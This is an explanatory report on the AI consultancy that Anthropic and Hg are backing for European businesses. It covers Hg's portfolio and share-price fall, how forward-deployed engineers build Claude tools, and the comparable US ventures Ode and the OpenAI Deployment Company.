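# The AI consultancy that Anthropic and Hg are setting up for European businesses

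## Who Anthropic and Hg are and what an embedded AI engineer does

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, and Hg, a private-equity firm in London, planned to back a new company that would place AI engineers and consultants inside European businesses. Hg confirmed its investment on 3 November in a press release, *New AI transformation company raises funding to advance AI adoption in Europe* (2026), and so did its listed fund, HgCapital Trust, in *Hg invests in new AI venture alongside Anthropic*. The company is due to launch before the end of the year but, as of early December, does not appear to have done so. The backers have not disclosed the terms.

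### Anthropic and Claude

Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and has been a public company since 19 November 2026. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions, produce computer code and, once an engineer connects them to other software, carry out multi-step tasks. Companies buy Claude for coding, research, document work, customer support and security, according to The European's *Claude maker Anthropic valued at nearly $1tn after record AI funding round*. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic put its run-rate revenue above $47bn. A run rate projects current sales over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher and less certain than audited sales.

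A business can pay for Claude in two ways. With a subscription, it pays a regular fee for each employee who uses Claude through Anthropic's applications. With payment by use, the business's own software sends text to Claude and gets text back, and Anthropic charges for the number of tokens (fragments of words) sent and received. Many large customers do both.

A company with a subscription needs little outside help, since a lawyer or an accountant can open the application and type. A company that pays by use, however, needs someone to write the software that decides which text to send, when to send it and what to do with the answer, and most mid-sized companies have few people who have done this before. Jon Gray, the president of the American investment firm Blackstone, called the shortage of skilled implementers one of the main bottlenecks to companies' adoption of AI. He said this in the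 joint release in which Anthropic (2026), Blackstone and others announced the American services company now called Ode, so he was describing the market for a company his firm had just invested in.

### Hg, its funds and its companies

A private-equity firm raises money from investors, buys companies, tries to make them more valuable and sells them, usually after some years. Its managers commonly earn a yearly fee on the money and a share of the profit. Hg invests almost entirely in software and services for businesses, covering payroll, tax and accounting, legal compliance, insurance, healthcare IT and a few related fields. Hg (2026) reports that on 31 March 2026 it managed about $110bn for more than 200 institutions, including pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, and owned around 60 companies with over 140,000 employees. It puts the companies' combined enterprise value at more than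 $190bn. This exceeds the money Hg manages because enterprise value counts a company's debt as well as its shares.

Hg looks for companies that sell subscriptions to many small customers and keep at least 90% of them. It buys through three series of funds, which differ mainly in how much equity they put into each company. Hg Saturn typically invests more than $1bn, Hg Genesis more than €500m and Hg Mercury more than €100m.

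Ordinary savers cannot easily join funds like these, but they can buy shares in HgCapital Trust (HgT), a fund on the London Stock Exchange that invests in Hg's deals alongside the institutions. When Hg bought into Nourish, a British maker of social care software, in August 2026, HgT invested about £20m and the institutions invested through the Mercury fund, according to HgCapital Trust's *Hg announces an investment in Nourish*. HgT accounts for a small part of the money Hg manages. HgCapital Trust's *Hg announces the full exit of Gen II* estimates its net assets at about £2.4bn in October 2026. In the European venture, HgT is investing alongside clients of the Saturn fund.

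Quantios is a recent example of the full cycle. Hg created the company, which sells software to trust and corporate-services firms, in 2023 by merging TrustQuay with another business. In July 2026 it agreed to sell Quantios to Vista Equity Partners, another private-equity firm. HgT's own stake fetched about £13m, 31% more than its previous value of £10m in HgT's accounts, according to HgCapital Trust's *Hg announces the full exit of Quantios* (2026). This gain doesn't measure Hg's return on the money it originally paid.

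Buyers often price a company as a multiple of its EBITDA, meaning its profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. An owner who raises EBITDA by one pound therefore hopes to collect several pounds at the sale, and Hg hopes to use AI to raise it. Hg counts more than 1,600 AI projects across its companies, with a budgeted effect on EBITDA of about $260m. At an illustrative multiple of fifteen, that would add $3.9bn to the companies' value, or about 2% of the $190bn. So far this is a modest gain, and the $260m is a planned figure rather than money already earned.

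Hg wants a good deal more. Its targets for each portfolio company in 2026, which Edison Investment Research's *Edison issues report on HgT (HGT)* lists, include:

- three times the engineering productivity
- automation of 40% of support functions
- use of AI tools at a rate of 70%
- two percentage points more EBITDA margin
- more than 10% of new bookings from AI products

According to HgCapital Trust's *Hg to increase strategic investment in HgT*, about a fifth of the companies had passed the last of these by June. The other four dozen or so are behind, at least by this measure, though their owner has asked them for AI products.

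A new consultancy normally has to win its clients one by one, and each of them wants to know who else has hired it. Hg can introduce this one to dozens of chief executives at its portfolio companies, and it also appoints directors to the companies' boards and sees their budgets. The companies resemble one another, so a method for adding an AI assistant to payroll software probably carries over, with some changes, to tax software. Portfolio companies don't have to hire the European venture, though, and Hg already has an in-house unit, Catalyst, that does similar work. Catalyst's engineers, product managers and designers work inside Hg's companies, as part of a wider team of about 150 AI specialists. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, one person familiar with the plans expected the new company to work alongside that team.

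### The forward-deployed engineer

HgT's announcement describes the European venture's staff as forward-deployed engineers, meaning software engineers who work for a supplier but build and run software inside a client's business. The phrase is military in origin, and the job is closely associated with Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software founded in 2003. Its first customers included US intelligence agencies, which could not hand their data to a supplier and often could not explain to an outsider exactly what they needed, so Palantir sent engineers to them. The engineers adapted the software on site, and when several customers needed the same thing, Palantir could build it into the standard product.

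*Anthropic and OpenAI launch two enterprise AI services companies* (Bruno, 2026) says that Anthropic's American venture is modelled on how Palantir works. PE Insights' *Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman explore AI joint venture with Anthropic*, published earlier that year during the talks with Blackstone, describes that model as software combined with consulting.

The drawback of forward-deployed teams is their cost. A software company can sell another copy of its product at almost no extra cost, but a forward-deployed team needs more engineers to take on another client, and good ones are expensive. Until recently, mostly governments and very large companies could afford them. Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs, another founding investor in Ode, said the American company would be "democratizing access to forward-deployed engineers" for mid-sized firms. It is not yet clear whether prices will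 fall far enough for that.

### One engagement, step by step

Anthropic gave an example of the work in *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026). The client is a group of doctors' practices on several sites, whose clinicians lose hours each day to documentation, medical coding, compliance reviews and prior authorisations. Anthropic describes how such a job begins and promises long-term support, but leaves out most of the work in between. The best guide to that work is the usual practice of building software on language models.

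A small team of engineers starts by asking the clinicians and IT staff where their time goes. Suppose they settle on prior authorisation, the approval American insurers require before they pay for certain treatments. When a doctor orders a knee scan, someone in the office looks up the insurer's conditions, searches the patient's notes for proof that physiotherapy has failed, and copies the evidence into a form. This is a promising task for Claude because it comes up many times a day, is almost entirely reading and writing, and produces a document that a person can check before it goes out. Choosing the treatment would be a much less suitable task. The engineers also need to time how long the job takes staff now, so they can tell later whether the tool helped.

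Claude has no information about the patient, so the engineers next connect it to the practice's data. They write a program that fetches the relevant notes from the records system, adds the insurer's conditions and a set of instructions, and sends everything to Claude. Claude returns a draft of the request, with a pointer to the note behind each statement. In a more flexible design, Claude can also return a request for a missing record, such as the physiotherapy record. The program then checks that the member of staff is allowed to see that record, fetches it and sends it to Claude. This stage tends to take much of the labour, and little of the work has to do with AI. Two clinics may record the same treatment in different ways, the records system may be old, and privacy law limits who can see what. A careful team lets the program read records but not change them, and keeps a log of everything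 the program sends.

To test the tool, the engineers collect a few hundred old requests for which the practice already knows the right answer, run Claude on all of them, and have clinicians mark the drafts. Ordinary software either passes or fails such a test, but a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so the team measures an error rate. The kind of error also matters, because overlooking one of the insurer's conditions wastes a few days, whereas inventing a course of physiotherapy gives the insurer false information. The engineers change the instructions or the way the program picks out notes, then run the cases again. When the error rate is low enough for a human reviewer to catch the remaining mistakes, one clinic tries the tool on live requests while the others carry on as before.

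In a handover, the practice's own people take charge of the tool. Staff learn what it gets wrong and who has to approve a draft. The IT department receives the code, the instructions, the test cases and a plan for when Claude is unavailable. However, Anthropic set up the American company because community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems lack the staff to build and run such systems. A client in that position may take over the daily work and still depend on the engineers for all the technical work behind it.

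The system will still need someone to maintain it, because the model changes. Anthropic wrote in the joint release that Claude's capabilities shift on a "monthly or even weekly basis", and that the systems companies build on it have to evolve too. A newer model may be able to read a patient's whole file at once, which makes the code for picking out notes unnecessary. It may also word its drafts a little differently and so cause errors in the program that fills in the form. It is sensible to run the old test cases on each new model before switching to it, so those few hundred cases are among the more valuable things the engineers leave behind. Anthropic argues that engineers who work closely with its research and product teams can design for such changes from the start. Those engineers may well hear of changes earlier than others, but any competent firm that has the test cases can do the testing.

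The typical European client will probably be different. Stanciuc names software companies that sell to other businesses as the venture's main targets, along with other white-collar industries. The engineers are to help design new AI products and support existing projects. When they help design a product, their work goes into something the client sells. If they built a tool for writing up care notes inside a company like Nourish, every care provider that uses Nourish's software could have it with the next update. The tool and any mistakes in it would therefore reach far more people than in the American example.

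### How this differs from strategy advice and IT projects

A strategy consultant studies a company for some weeks or months and recommends what it should do, but the client has to find someone to carry out the recommendation. Ward-Brennan (2026) observed in *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture* that the large consulting firms have until now concentrated on advising clients about adopting AI. An embedded engineer may give much the same advice in the first week, but then has to make it work, and finds out fairly soon if it was wrong.

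In a large IT installation, such as a new accounting system, the client typically agrees a long specification with a systems integrator, a firm that fits together software from several makers. The integrator then spends a year or more configuring the product, moving the data across and training staff. Fixing the specification early makes sense when the product is stable and thousands of people must change over on the same day. It suits a language model less well, because nobody knows how accurately Claude will handle a task until someone has tried it on the client's own documents, and the model may have been replaced by the time the project ends. A small team that builds a rough version in the first weeks can find out how accurate Claude is before the client has spent much money.

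In practice the two kinds of work overlap. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC all belong to the Claude Partner Network, Anthropic's programme for outside firms that install Claude, and Anthropic credits such firms with leading this work at the world's largest companies. An integrator can also place engineers in a client's offices. A group of practices that wanted Claude in every clinic, connected to every insurer, would soon need the schedules, training plans and sign-offs of a conventional IT project, whoever employed the engineers.

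## How Hg and Anthropic came to work together, 2024 to September 2026

### First use of Claude and the launch of Catalyst

Hg and the press differ by about a year on when the collaboration began. Stanciuc, following the *Financial Times*, writes that Anthropic has worked with Hg's portfolio companies since 2024. On 21 September 2026, Hg (2026) announced that it was celebrating three years of work with Anthropic, which would mean the collaboration began in autumn 2023. HgCapital Trust had said in June that Hg's partnerships with AI companies, including Anthropic, ran "from 2023 onwards".

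The two dates probably refer to different things. A private-equity firm can sign an agreement with a supplier and try its models in-house months before any company it owns builds something with them. Most likely, the two firms began working together in 2023, the year Anthropic released the first version of Claude, and portfolio companies followed in 2024. Hg does not appear to have said which company was first or what that company used Claude for.

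Anthropic was one of several suppliers. HgT's June announcement also lists Replit and Cognition, whose tools write software; Forethought and Fin, which sell AI agents for customer service; and Clay, which helps sales teams find customers. A portfolio company that wanted to answer its customers' questions automatically could buy a finished agent from Fin or build its own on Claude. Building one required engineers who had done such work before, and they were scarce.

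Hg launched its Catalyst unit in November 2025 with more than 80 people in London and New York. Each small team builds a product for one of Hg's portfolio companies to sell. The teams work much like forward-deployed engineers, except that Hg both employs them and owns the client.

By the time of the launch, Catalyst had helped to release more than 15 products. One was GSmart AI, made for GTreasury, whose software helps companies manage their cash. Hg credits GSmart AI with speeding up GTreasury's growth and attracting a strategic investor, and calls the sale its first AI-driven exit. It also reports that some of the products raised bookings from new customers by more than 40% in their first year, but does not say how many. Hg did not mention Anthropic in the announcement, so it is unclear which of the products run on Claude.

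### The fall in HgT's shares

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released a legal tool for Claude Cowork, its application for office work. The tool reviews contracts and sorts non-disclosure agreements, among other things. In the following days, investors sold shares in many companies that supply software and data to professionals. Global software shares lost more than $800bn, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic launches AI tools for investment banking, HR and design*.

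Citywire's *HgCapital slides 9% as new Anthropic tool shakes up software* reported that HgT's shares fell 9% in one morning to 368p, their lowest price since October 2023. The fall was almost certainly on 3 or 4 February, the Tuesday or Wednesday after the release. By then the shares had lost 26.5% since the Tuesday of the previous week. JP Morgan Cazenove, a stockbroker, lowered its recommendation from "overweight" to "neutral" the same day, citing the "uncertain outlook for software valuations" and "AI disruption concerns".

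The legal tool cannot explain the whole fall. If the shares were at 368p after falling 26.5%, they started at about 500p, and the 9% fall that morning implies they were at about 404p the evening before. Nearly three quarters of the drop had therefore already happened by then, and the drop seems to have begun a few days before Anthropic released the tool. HgT had roughly 453m shares in September, so the whole fall comes to about £600m.

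Accounting software made up 31% of HgT's portfolio, payroll 22% and legal compliance 19%. People in all these fields spend much of the day reading documents, applying rules and filling in forms, which language models do fairly well. An accountancy practice that pays for ten users of a bookkeeping program may need only six if Claude reads the invoices and drafts the tax returns. A software company that charges per user would then lose 40% of its income from that practice. The practice may also find it easier to change supplier, because fewer staff have to learn a new program. And since AI has made software much cheaper to write, a new rival needs less money to start.

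The shares could fall well before any of this showed up in sales, because investors value a software company on the profits they expect many years ahead. The simplest valuation formula divides next year's profit by the difference between the return investors want and the rate at which profits grow. If investors want 10% and expect growth of 5%, they will pay 20 times next year's profit. If they then expect only 3% growth, they will pay about 14 times, or 29% less, even though next year's profit is the same. HgT's share price is also partly a guess, since most of the trust's holdings do not trade on any exchange.

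Payroll software is probably safer than the fall in the shares suggested. Matthew Brockman, Hg's chief investment officer, judges whether a company is likely to do well out of AI by what Hg's *A new lens* calls the "four Ds": domain, data, distribution and deterministic. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Employers have to deduct the correct tax on every payslip, and a language model's answers can vary, so a well-designed AI agent would use a payroll program for the calculation. Legal compliance software has less of this protection where customers use it mainly to search and draft text. Even in payroll, the need for a reliable calculation does little to protect the number of paying users.

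### Hg's answer in June

Shares in HgCapital Trust (HgT) kept falling until 21 May, when they were down 36% for the year. Listed software companies began to recover earlier. The IGV index, which follows North American software shares, reached its low on 10 April and then rose 40%. By 2 June it was down 1% for the year, while HgT was down 21%. In the 4 June announcement that gave these figures, HgT called the sell-off in software "sharp and indiscriminate".

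That afternoon Hg's managers met investors and analysts in London to explain why AI would help its companies. Catalyst by then had about 100 people. Hg again cited its 1,600 AI projects and their $260m of budgeted EBITDA, an average of about $160,000 a project. That is probably close to the yearly cost of employing one experienced engineer in London. The amounts probably vary widely, with a few large projects and many that save someone a little time.

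A budgeted gain may not become profit. A tool that saves a support team two hours a day adds nothing to EBITDA until the company employs fewer people or does more business with the same number. The engineers and tokens also cost money, and some of the growth that a company credits to AI might have happened anyway. Hg warns in the small print of its fact page that actual performance may differ substantially from its projections.

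The figures from Catalyst's launch give some idea of progress since. The last column below shows the matching targets from the list Edison Investment Research published in June.

| Measure | November 2025 | March to June 2026 | Target for each company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering productivity | nearly 2 times | up to 2.7 times, at leading companies | 3 times |
| Companies with over 10% of bookings from AI | more than 10, out of 55 or more | about 20%, out of around 60 | over 10% of new bookings |
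| Effect of AI on EBITDA | more than $130m | about $260m, budgeted | 2 percentage points more margin |

The number of companies with substantial AI sales has hardly changed. Hg counted more than 10 in November, and a fifth of 60 is 12. In engineering, even the leading companies had not reached the target by the end of March.

The $130m and $260m figures for the effect on EBITDA probably measure different things, because Hg described the first as gains that its AI projects were delivering and the second as a budget. The gains are also unlikely to have doubled in the six weeks between Hg publishing the $130m and 31 December 2025, the date HgT gives for the $260m. If the figures do measure different things, perhaps half of the budgeted gains had arrived by the end of the year, but Hg's definitions are too loose to be sure.

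The budget would also provide less than the margin target requires. A gain of $260m equals two percentage points of margin on $13bn in sales. Hg's companies are together worth more than $190bn, almost fifteen times that sales figure, which would be a very high multiple even for software. Their sales are probably a good deal larger, so the $260m would add less than two points.

Hg also promised to buy more shares in HgT on the stock market. Hg's partners and employees held about 6% of the trust, and Hg planned to raise the combined holding of staff and firm to over 15%. The extra nine percentage points amount to about 41m shares, which would cost about £160m at £4 each. By comparison, Steven Batchelor, Hg's co-chief executive, said partners and employees already had more than £600m invested in Hg's funds, with at least £800m more committed to new ones.

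A purchase like this is better evidence of confidence than a presentation, because Hg will lose money if it is wrong about its companies. Hg also had another reason to buy, because it manages HgT, and a share price far below the value of the trust's assets makes it harder for the trust to raise new money.

So far Hg has bought slowly. It made its first purchase on 12 June, and on 7 September the holding stood at 6.0%, according to HgCapital Trust's *Holding(s) in Company & Update on Hg Shareholding*. The September figure covers only the firm and certain senior people, who had held about 5.3% in June, so their holding grew by about 0.7 percentage points in three months. At that rate Hg would need roughly three years to pass 15%, which is just about compatible with its promise to do so over the "medium term".

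### The September agreement

In the announcement of 21 September, Hg said it was extending its collaboration with Anthropic "to bring agentic AI capabilities across the portfolio". Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks. In accounting software, for example, an agent might find an unpaid invoice, check it against the contract and draft a reminder for someone to approve.

The agreement seems mainly to extend help to more companies, since Catalyst's teams can work with only some at a time and an arrangement for the whole portfolio could reach all of them. Hg already had ways to share what one company learns with the others. Hg's *Driving AI Transformation* reports more than 120 hackathons, courses, summits and other events a year, and describes an online platform, HIVE, where the companies can collaborate.

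The agreement's practical effect is harder to judge. Such a deal might bring the companies lower prices, early access to new models or help from Anthropic's engineers, and these would be worth very different amounts. Neither the price Hg's companies pay for Claude nor any promise to buy a minimum amount appears to be public.

Anthropic seems to have publicised the agreement less than Hg did. Its list of announcements, *Partnerships*, includes an agreement with Accenture on 18 September and a commitment to an American research programme on 8 October, but nothing about Hg between those dates. This is not very surprising, since Hg's companies can account for only a small part of Anthropic's revenue.

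### Whether Hg is turning a threat into a business

One possible reading of these events is that Anthropic's tools threatened Hg's companies and Hg responded by going into business with Anthropic. HgT is to invest in the European venture, so its shareholders stand to gain if European companies spend more on installing AI, even if they spend less on software.

The order of events only partly supports this. Hg was working with Anthropic by 2024, and it launched Catalyst more than two months before HgT's shares fell. The share purchases, the wider agreement and the venture all came after the fall, but the first two built on what Hg was already doing.

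Hg itself describes AI as an opportunity, not as a threat that it is escaping. In June its other co-chief executive, JB Brian, called AI "a generational value creation opportunity for software", at least for companies with their own data and a firm place in their customers' daily work. Hg argues that agents will enlarge the market its companies can sell to, presumably because customers will pay for software to do work that they now pay people to do. JP Morgan Cazenove named the threat in February, before there was a venture to comment on. Stanciuc does not present the venture as a defence of Hg's holdings either. The explanation is therefore an inference from the timing, and neither Hg nor its best-known doubter seems to have put it forward.

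The venture looks much too small to work as a financial hedge. A 1% fall in the value of Hg's companies would be a loss of $1.9bn. A stake in a new consultancy would have to become extremely valuable to offset that, let alone a fall as large as February's.

The explanation works better for the companies themselves. If accountants are going to use agents for bookkeeping, a maker of accounting software is better off selling the agent than leaving that to another company. Events later in February give this some support. On the 24th Anthropic released more tools for Claude Cowork, for fields such as human resources and investment banking. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026) reported that it had developed them with partner companies, including the data provider FactSet. This time the partners' shares rose, according to Capital Brief. One day's trading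 is weak evidence, but investors seem to have seen some advantage in working with Anthropic.

Hg's companies also appear to be growing more slowly. In November 2025 Hg put their revenue growth at more than 20% a year, but its figure for the year to March 2026 was around 16%. Hg may have calculated the two figures differently, and growth can slow for many reasons unrelated to AI.

If AI is one of the causes, agents built on Claude would be only a partial remedy. A traditional accounting program costs its maker almost nothing each time a customer uses it, but the maker of one of these agents has to pay Anthropic for every task it does. Hg's companies could use agents to keep their customers and still earn a lower margin on each one. Anthropic would also still be free to release competing tools.

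## Two earlier ventures in the United States: Ode and the OpenAI Deployment Company

Before Anthropic agreed to back a company with Hg, it had set one up in the United States with other private-equity firms. That company, now called Ode, has dozens of clients and had about 100 engineers by August 2026. A week after Anthropic announced Ode, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of Anthropic's main rivals, announced a larger company of the same kind. The European venture has not opened yet, so the two American companies are the best guide to how such a business finds money and engineers and what it charges.

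### The money behind Ode

Anthropic announced the company on 4 May 2026 together with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Blackstone (2026) told investors in July that it manages about $1.35tn, roughly twelve times as much as Hg. Hellman & Friedman, which makes a small number of large investments, is close to Hg in size. Goldman Sachs, the bank, takes part through its asset-management business. The other five investors are the investment firms Apollo, General Atlantic and Leonard Green, the venture-capital firm Sequoia, and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves.

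The backers committed about $1.5bn in total. They did not publish how much each would put in, but the *Financial Times* reported the larger amounts from its sources, and Private Banker International repeated them. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman are to invest $300m each, and Goldman Sachs and General Atlantic $150m each. That leaves about $300m for Apollo, GIC, Leonard Green and Sequoia, or $75m each if they share it equally. This remainder is the least certain figure because it depends on how the total was rounded.

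A commitment is usually a promise to pay when the company asks for the money, so Ode may have received only part of it so far. The backers have not disclosed a valuation, so outsiders cannot work out how much each one owns. If they all paid the same price per share, Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each own about a fifth, and none could control Ode alone. Anthropic could own more if it also received shares for its name or its engineers' time.

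Goldman Sachs seems to have taken a smaller role since May. In the 15 July release that gave Ode its name, Hellman & Friedman (2026) listed the bank among the other investors, and only Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman presented the company. This fits the reported amounts, since Goldman's is half of theirs.

### Whom Ode was set up to serve

Ode is meant for mid-sized companies. According to GIC's *Anthropic Partners with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, and Goldman Sachs* (2026), the joint release of 4 May, the first clients would include the investors' portfolio companies and independent ones. The investors own or part-own hundreds of companies, and the *Financial Times* understood that Ode would begin with these.

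Blackstone can make the same introductions for Ode that Hg can make for the European venture, and if the work succeeds it gains both as a part-owner of Ode and from the client's higher profits. But it also has an interest on both sides of the contract. If a Blackstone company paid Ode too much, the investors in the fund that owns that company would bear the loss, while Ode's other shareholders would share in the gain. An independent client's decision to hire Ode is therefore better evidence that the work is worth the price.

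Ode is a legally separate company, but some of Anthropic's engineers and partnership staff work inside its team. Anthropic announced in May that Ode would also join the Claude Partner Network, which includes large consulting firms. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these firms as Ode's direct competitors.

### How Ode got its engineers

Ode got its first team by buying Fractional AI 17 days after the announcement. In 2024, Chris Taylor, Eddie Siegel and Travis May had founded the San Francisco firm, which builds AI systems for other companies, according to Business Wire's *The AI-Native Enterprise Services Firm Backed by Anthropic*. Ode did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). Taylor became Ode's chief executive and Siegel its chief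 technology officer, the jobs they had held at Fractional AI.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) reported that the purchase would end Fractional AI's partnership with OpenAI after 11 months. Anthropic and its co-investors thus gained a working team and took a partner away from a competitor. The deal also suggests that engineers of this kind can switch from one company's models to another's fairly quickly, because much of their work concerns the client's data and habits.

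By August Ode had roughly 100 engineers, more than half of them former start-up founders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months*. A Blackstone executive compared them to special forces rather than an army. At an illustrative $500,000 per engineer, the team would cost $50m a year, and $1.5bn would pay for it for thirty years. The backers must therefore expect Ode to become many times larger. Taylor has said he can imagine it as "a trillion-dollar company someday", which is roughly what investors valued Anthropic at earlier this year.

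In August, Ode made its second purchase, Casper Studios, a consultancy that Jay Singh founded in 2022 after working at LinkedIn. Singh and members of his staff joined Ode, according to CRN's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*. Ode again did not disclose the price. Casper does simpler work in larger quantities than Ode's original engineers, who build custom systems for harder problems. It connects Claude to programs that a client's staff already use and writes reusable instructions for common tasks. A client that has paid for one custom system will usually have dozens of smaller jobs that would not justify another, and Casper's methods suit those.

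Ode's engineers prefer Claude but can use a competitor's model where it fits the job better, which gives clients some protection against paying for an unsuitable model. It is hard to tell how much, because Anthropic is one of Ode's largest investors and has its own people on the team, and Ode does not appear to have published how often it chooses another company's model.

### What Ode's clients pay and what they get

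Most of what is public about Ode's contracts comes from *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*, a November report in *The Information*, an American technology publication. It describes private-equity firms and AI companies as still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers. The details below come from a French summary of that report, Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). AI agents wrote the summary, and nobody at the site read it before publication, so the finer points could contain errors.

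Ode had several dozen clients by then. About half were portfolio companies of its investors, including at least six of Blackstone's, and the rest were independent. Software and business services companies seem to make up about half of the clients, although Ode's founders introduced it with examples such as community banks and regional health systems.

Most clients pay a fixed fee for Ode to build and launch a tool. They own the resulting software and can keep using it, or even sell it, without paying Ode a royalty. Anthropic, by contrast, tries to keep the software its own engineers design and license it to the client, and some companies have refused those terms. Ode can probably do without owning the code because its investors want other things from the work. Blackstone wants its portfolio companies to become more valuable, and Anthropic earns usage revenue from any tool that runs on Claude,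 whoever owns it.

The best-documented client is LogicGate, which makes software for managing risk and compliance. For a fixed fee in the low millions of dollars, Ode built it an agent that helps set up new customers, which used to take 120 days and now takes 90 or fewer. LogicGate owns the agent outright and has begun selling it to other companies, with a public launch planned for the end of November.

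The right to sell the agent matters because sales could recover LogicGate's fee much sooner than faster setup alone would. As a rough calculation, suppose the fee was $3m and a typical customer pays LogicGate $120,000 a year, starting when the software is ready to use. Getting the software ready a month earlier brings in about $10,000 more per customer, so LogicGate would need 300 new customers to recover the fee. That is a lot for a mid-sized software company, though LogicGate would need fewer if the agent also saved its staff time.

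Evidence from the other named clients is thinner. Sphera makes software for managing safety and environmental risks in companies' operations. Ode says a tool it built there cut bottlenecks in slow operational tasks by 70%. The Next Web pointed out that this self-reported figure covers one tool at one client and has no baseline. Without a baseline, readers can't tell how much time the tool saved. Ode is also working with PointClickCare, which makes software for healthcare providers, and with the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman, a Blackstone company, but no results from either seem to be public.

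Ode would like more clients to pay according to results. Fewer than 10% now pay a performance bonus, and the difficulty is measuring performance. At LogicGate, for example, the two sides would have to agree on how long it took to set up a customer before the agent was in use, and how much of the 30 days saved was due to the agent rather than to better training or simpler customers. Ode therefore settles such terms only after the client has signed and an exploratory phase has produced some data. By then the client has less room to bargain, but Ode also has a better idea of what it can promise.

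Some of Ode's executives first suggested investing in clients instead. Blackstone's staff rejected this and preferred bonuses, generally tied to an EBITDA target for one division. But so far, every Blackstone company that uses Ode pays a fixed fee. This is a little surprising, because Blackstone can see the accounts of both companies and should find it easier than most to agree on a baseline.

Hyde, a smaller competitor backed by Bain Capital Ventures and General Catalyst, has gone further in tying its revenue to results. Nearly half of its contracted revenue depends on outcomes such as meeting a target for car sales. Hyde sends two engineers for about four weeks and charges a continuing fee for its platform. Payment by results is probably easier for short jobs like these, where both sides can measure the outcome, than for a system that changes how a whole department works.

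### Jon Gray's remark about demand

In October, a few days before news of the Hg deal broke, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said that Ode could not keep up with customer demand, which was growing almost parabolically. 凤凰网's *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (2026), a Chinese news report, quoted the remark in translation.

As an investor, Gray had good reason to want people to believe that businesses were queuing for Claude. Besides its reported $300m in Ode, Blackstone has invested directly in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it helped set up a financing platform that began with $35bn for AI computing equipment. Anthropic was also about a month from listing its shares when Gray made the remark.

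Still, he may well be right. Ode's purchase of a second consultancy within four months fits with a staff shortage. But a company as small as Ode can run out of engineers without enormous demand. If each client needs three engineers, 100 engineers can serve 33 clients at a time, and Ode has several dozen. Sales figures would be better evidence than Gray's remark, but Ode had published none by August.

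In October Anthropic announced a $100m programme to ease the shortage of engineers by training 10,000 deployment engineers at its clients and partners by the end of 2027. That is $10,000 a person, enough for a good course but a small fraction of a year's salary. Most of the trainees will presumably stay with their current employers, so the programme may help Anthropic's other partners more than it helps Ode.

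### The OpenAI Deployment Company

Bruno writes that on 4 May, the day of Anthropic's announcement, *Bloomberg* reported that OpenAI was planning a similar company. OpenAI (2026) confirmed the plans a week later. The OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, started with more than $4bn, over two and a half times as much as Ode. OpenAI owns most of the company and controls it.

Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) put DeployCo's value at $10bn before new investment. Adding $4bn in cash brings that to $14bn, so the new investors would own about 29% if they bought ordinary shares at that price, leaving up to 71% for OpenAI. *OpenAI Launches Enterprise AI Deployment Company*, from the minor outlet The Technology Express, adds that OpenAI's shares carry extra votes. If so, OpenAI could sell much more of the company and still control it.

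The investors agreed to the $10bn figure when DeployCo had barely begun, so it should not be confused with a price paid for an established business. They were presumably paying for DeployCo's connection to OpenAI, including early knowledge of new models and introductions to customers.

OpenAI counts 19 partners in the company and names 15 of them. The private-equity firm TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield next in rank. The others include SoftBank, the Spanish bank BBVA and three firms that sell consulting or IT services themselves: Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey. Bruno also lists the investment firm Dragoneer. Goldman Sachs appears on both companies' own lists, so Bruno is wrong that the two ventures have no investors in common. Axios identified Goldman Sachs as the only investor in both.

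### The return OpenAI promised

Investors in the OpenAI Deployment Company took much less risk than it appears from the headline figures. According to Axios, OpenAI guaranteed them a return of at least 17.5% and capped their profits in exchange, though the official announcement mentions neither term.

Investors usually state such returns by the year. A 17.5% annual return on $4bn is $700m, and if DeployCo paid nothing out and the return compounded, it would owe investors about $9bn after five years. A consultancy would struggle to earn $700m a year; with 500 engineers, for example, it would need a yearly profit of $1.4m from each. The money would have to come from very fast growth, a sale of shares at a higher price or OpenAI. If the 17.5% is instead a single payment over the life of the investment, the total is $700m, which would be far easier to earn. Axios reports neither the period nor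 who would make up a shortfall.

Either way, the arrangement resembles a high-interest loan more than an ordinary purchase of shares. Under the cap, OpenAI gets most of the gain if DeployCo does extremely well, and under the guarantee, OpenAI or DeployCo bears much of the loss if it does badly. The guarantee also makes the $4bn weaker evidence that investors believe in this kind of business, since some may have invested because of the guarantee. No comparable promise to Ode's backers has been made public. If they have none, their smaller investment is arguably better evidence of confidence, although many also expect to gain through their portfolio companies.

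### Tomoro, Northslope and the first clients

Like Ode, DeployCo got its first engineers through an acquisition. On the day of the launch, OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Tomoro, a British AI consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro had built systems for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the Finnish mobile games maker Supercell. The deal needed regulators' approval, and the law firm Travers Smith advised Tomoro on merger and foreign investment rules.

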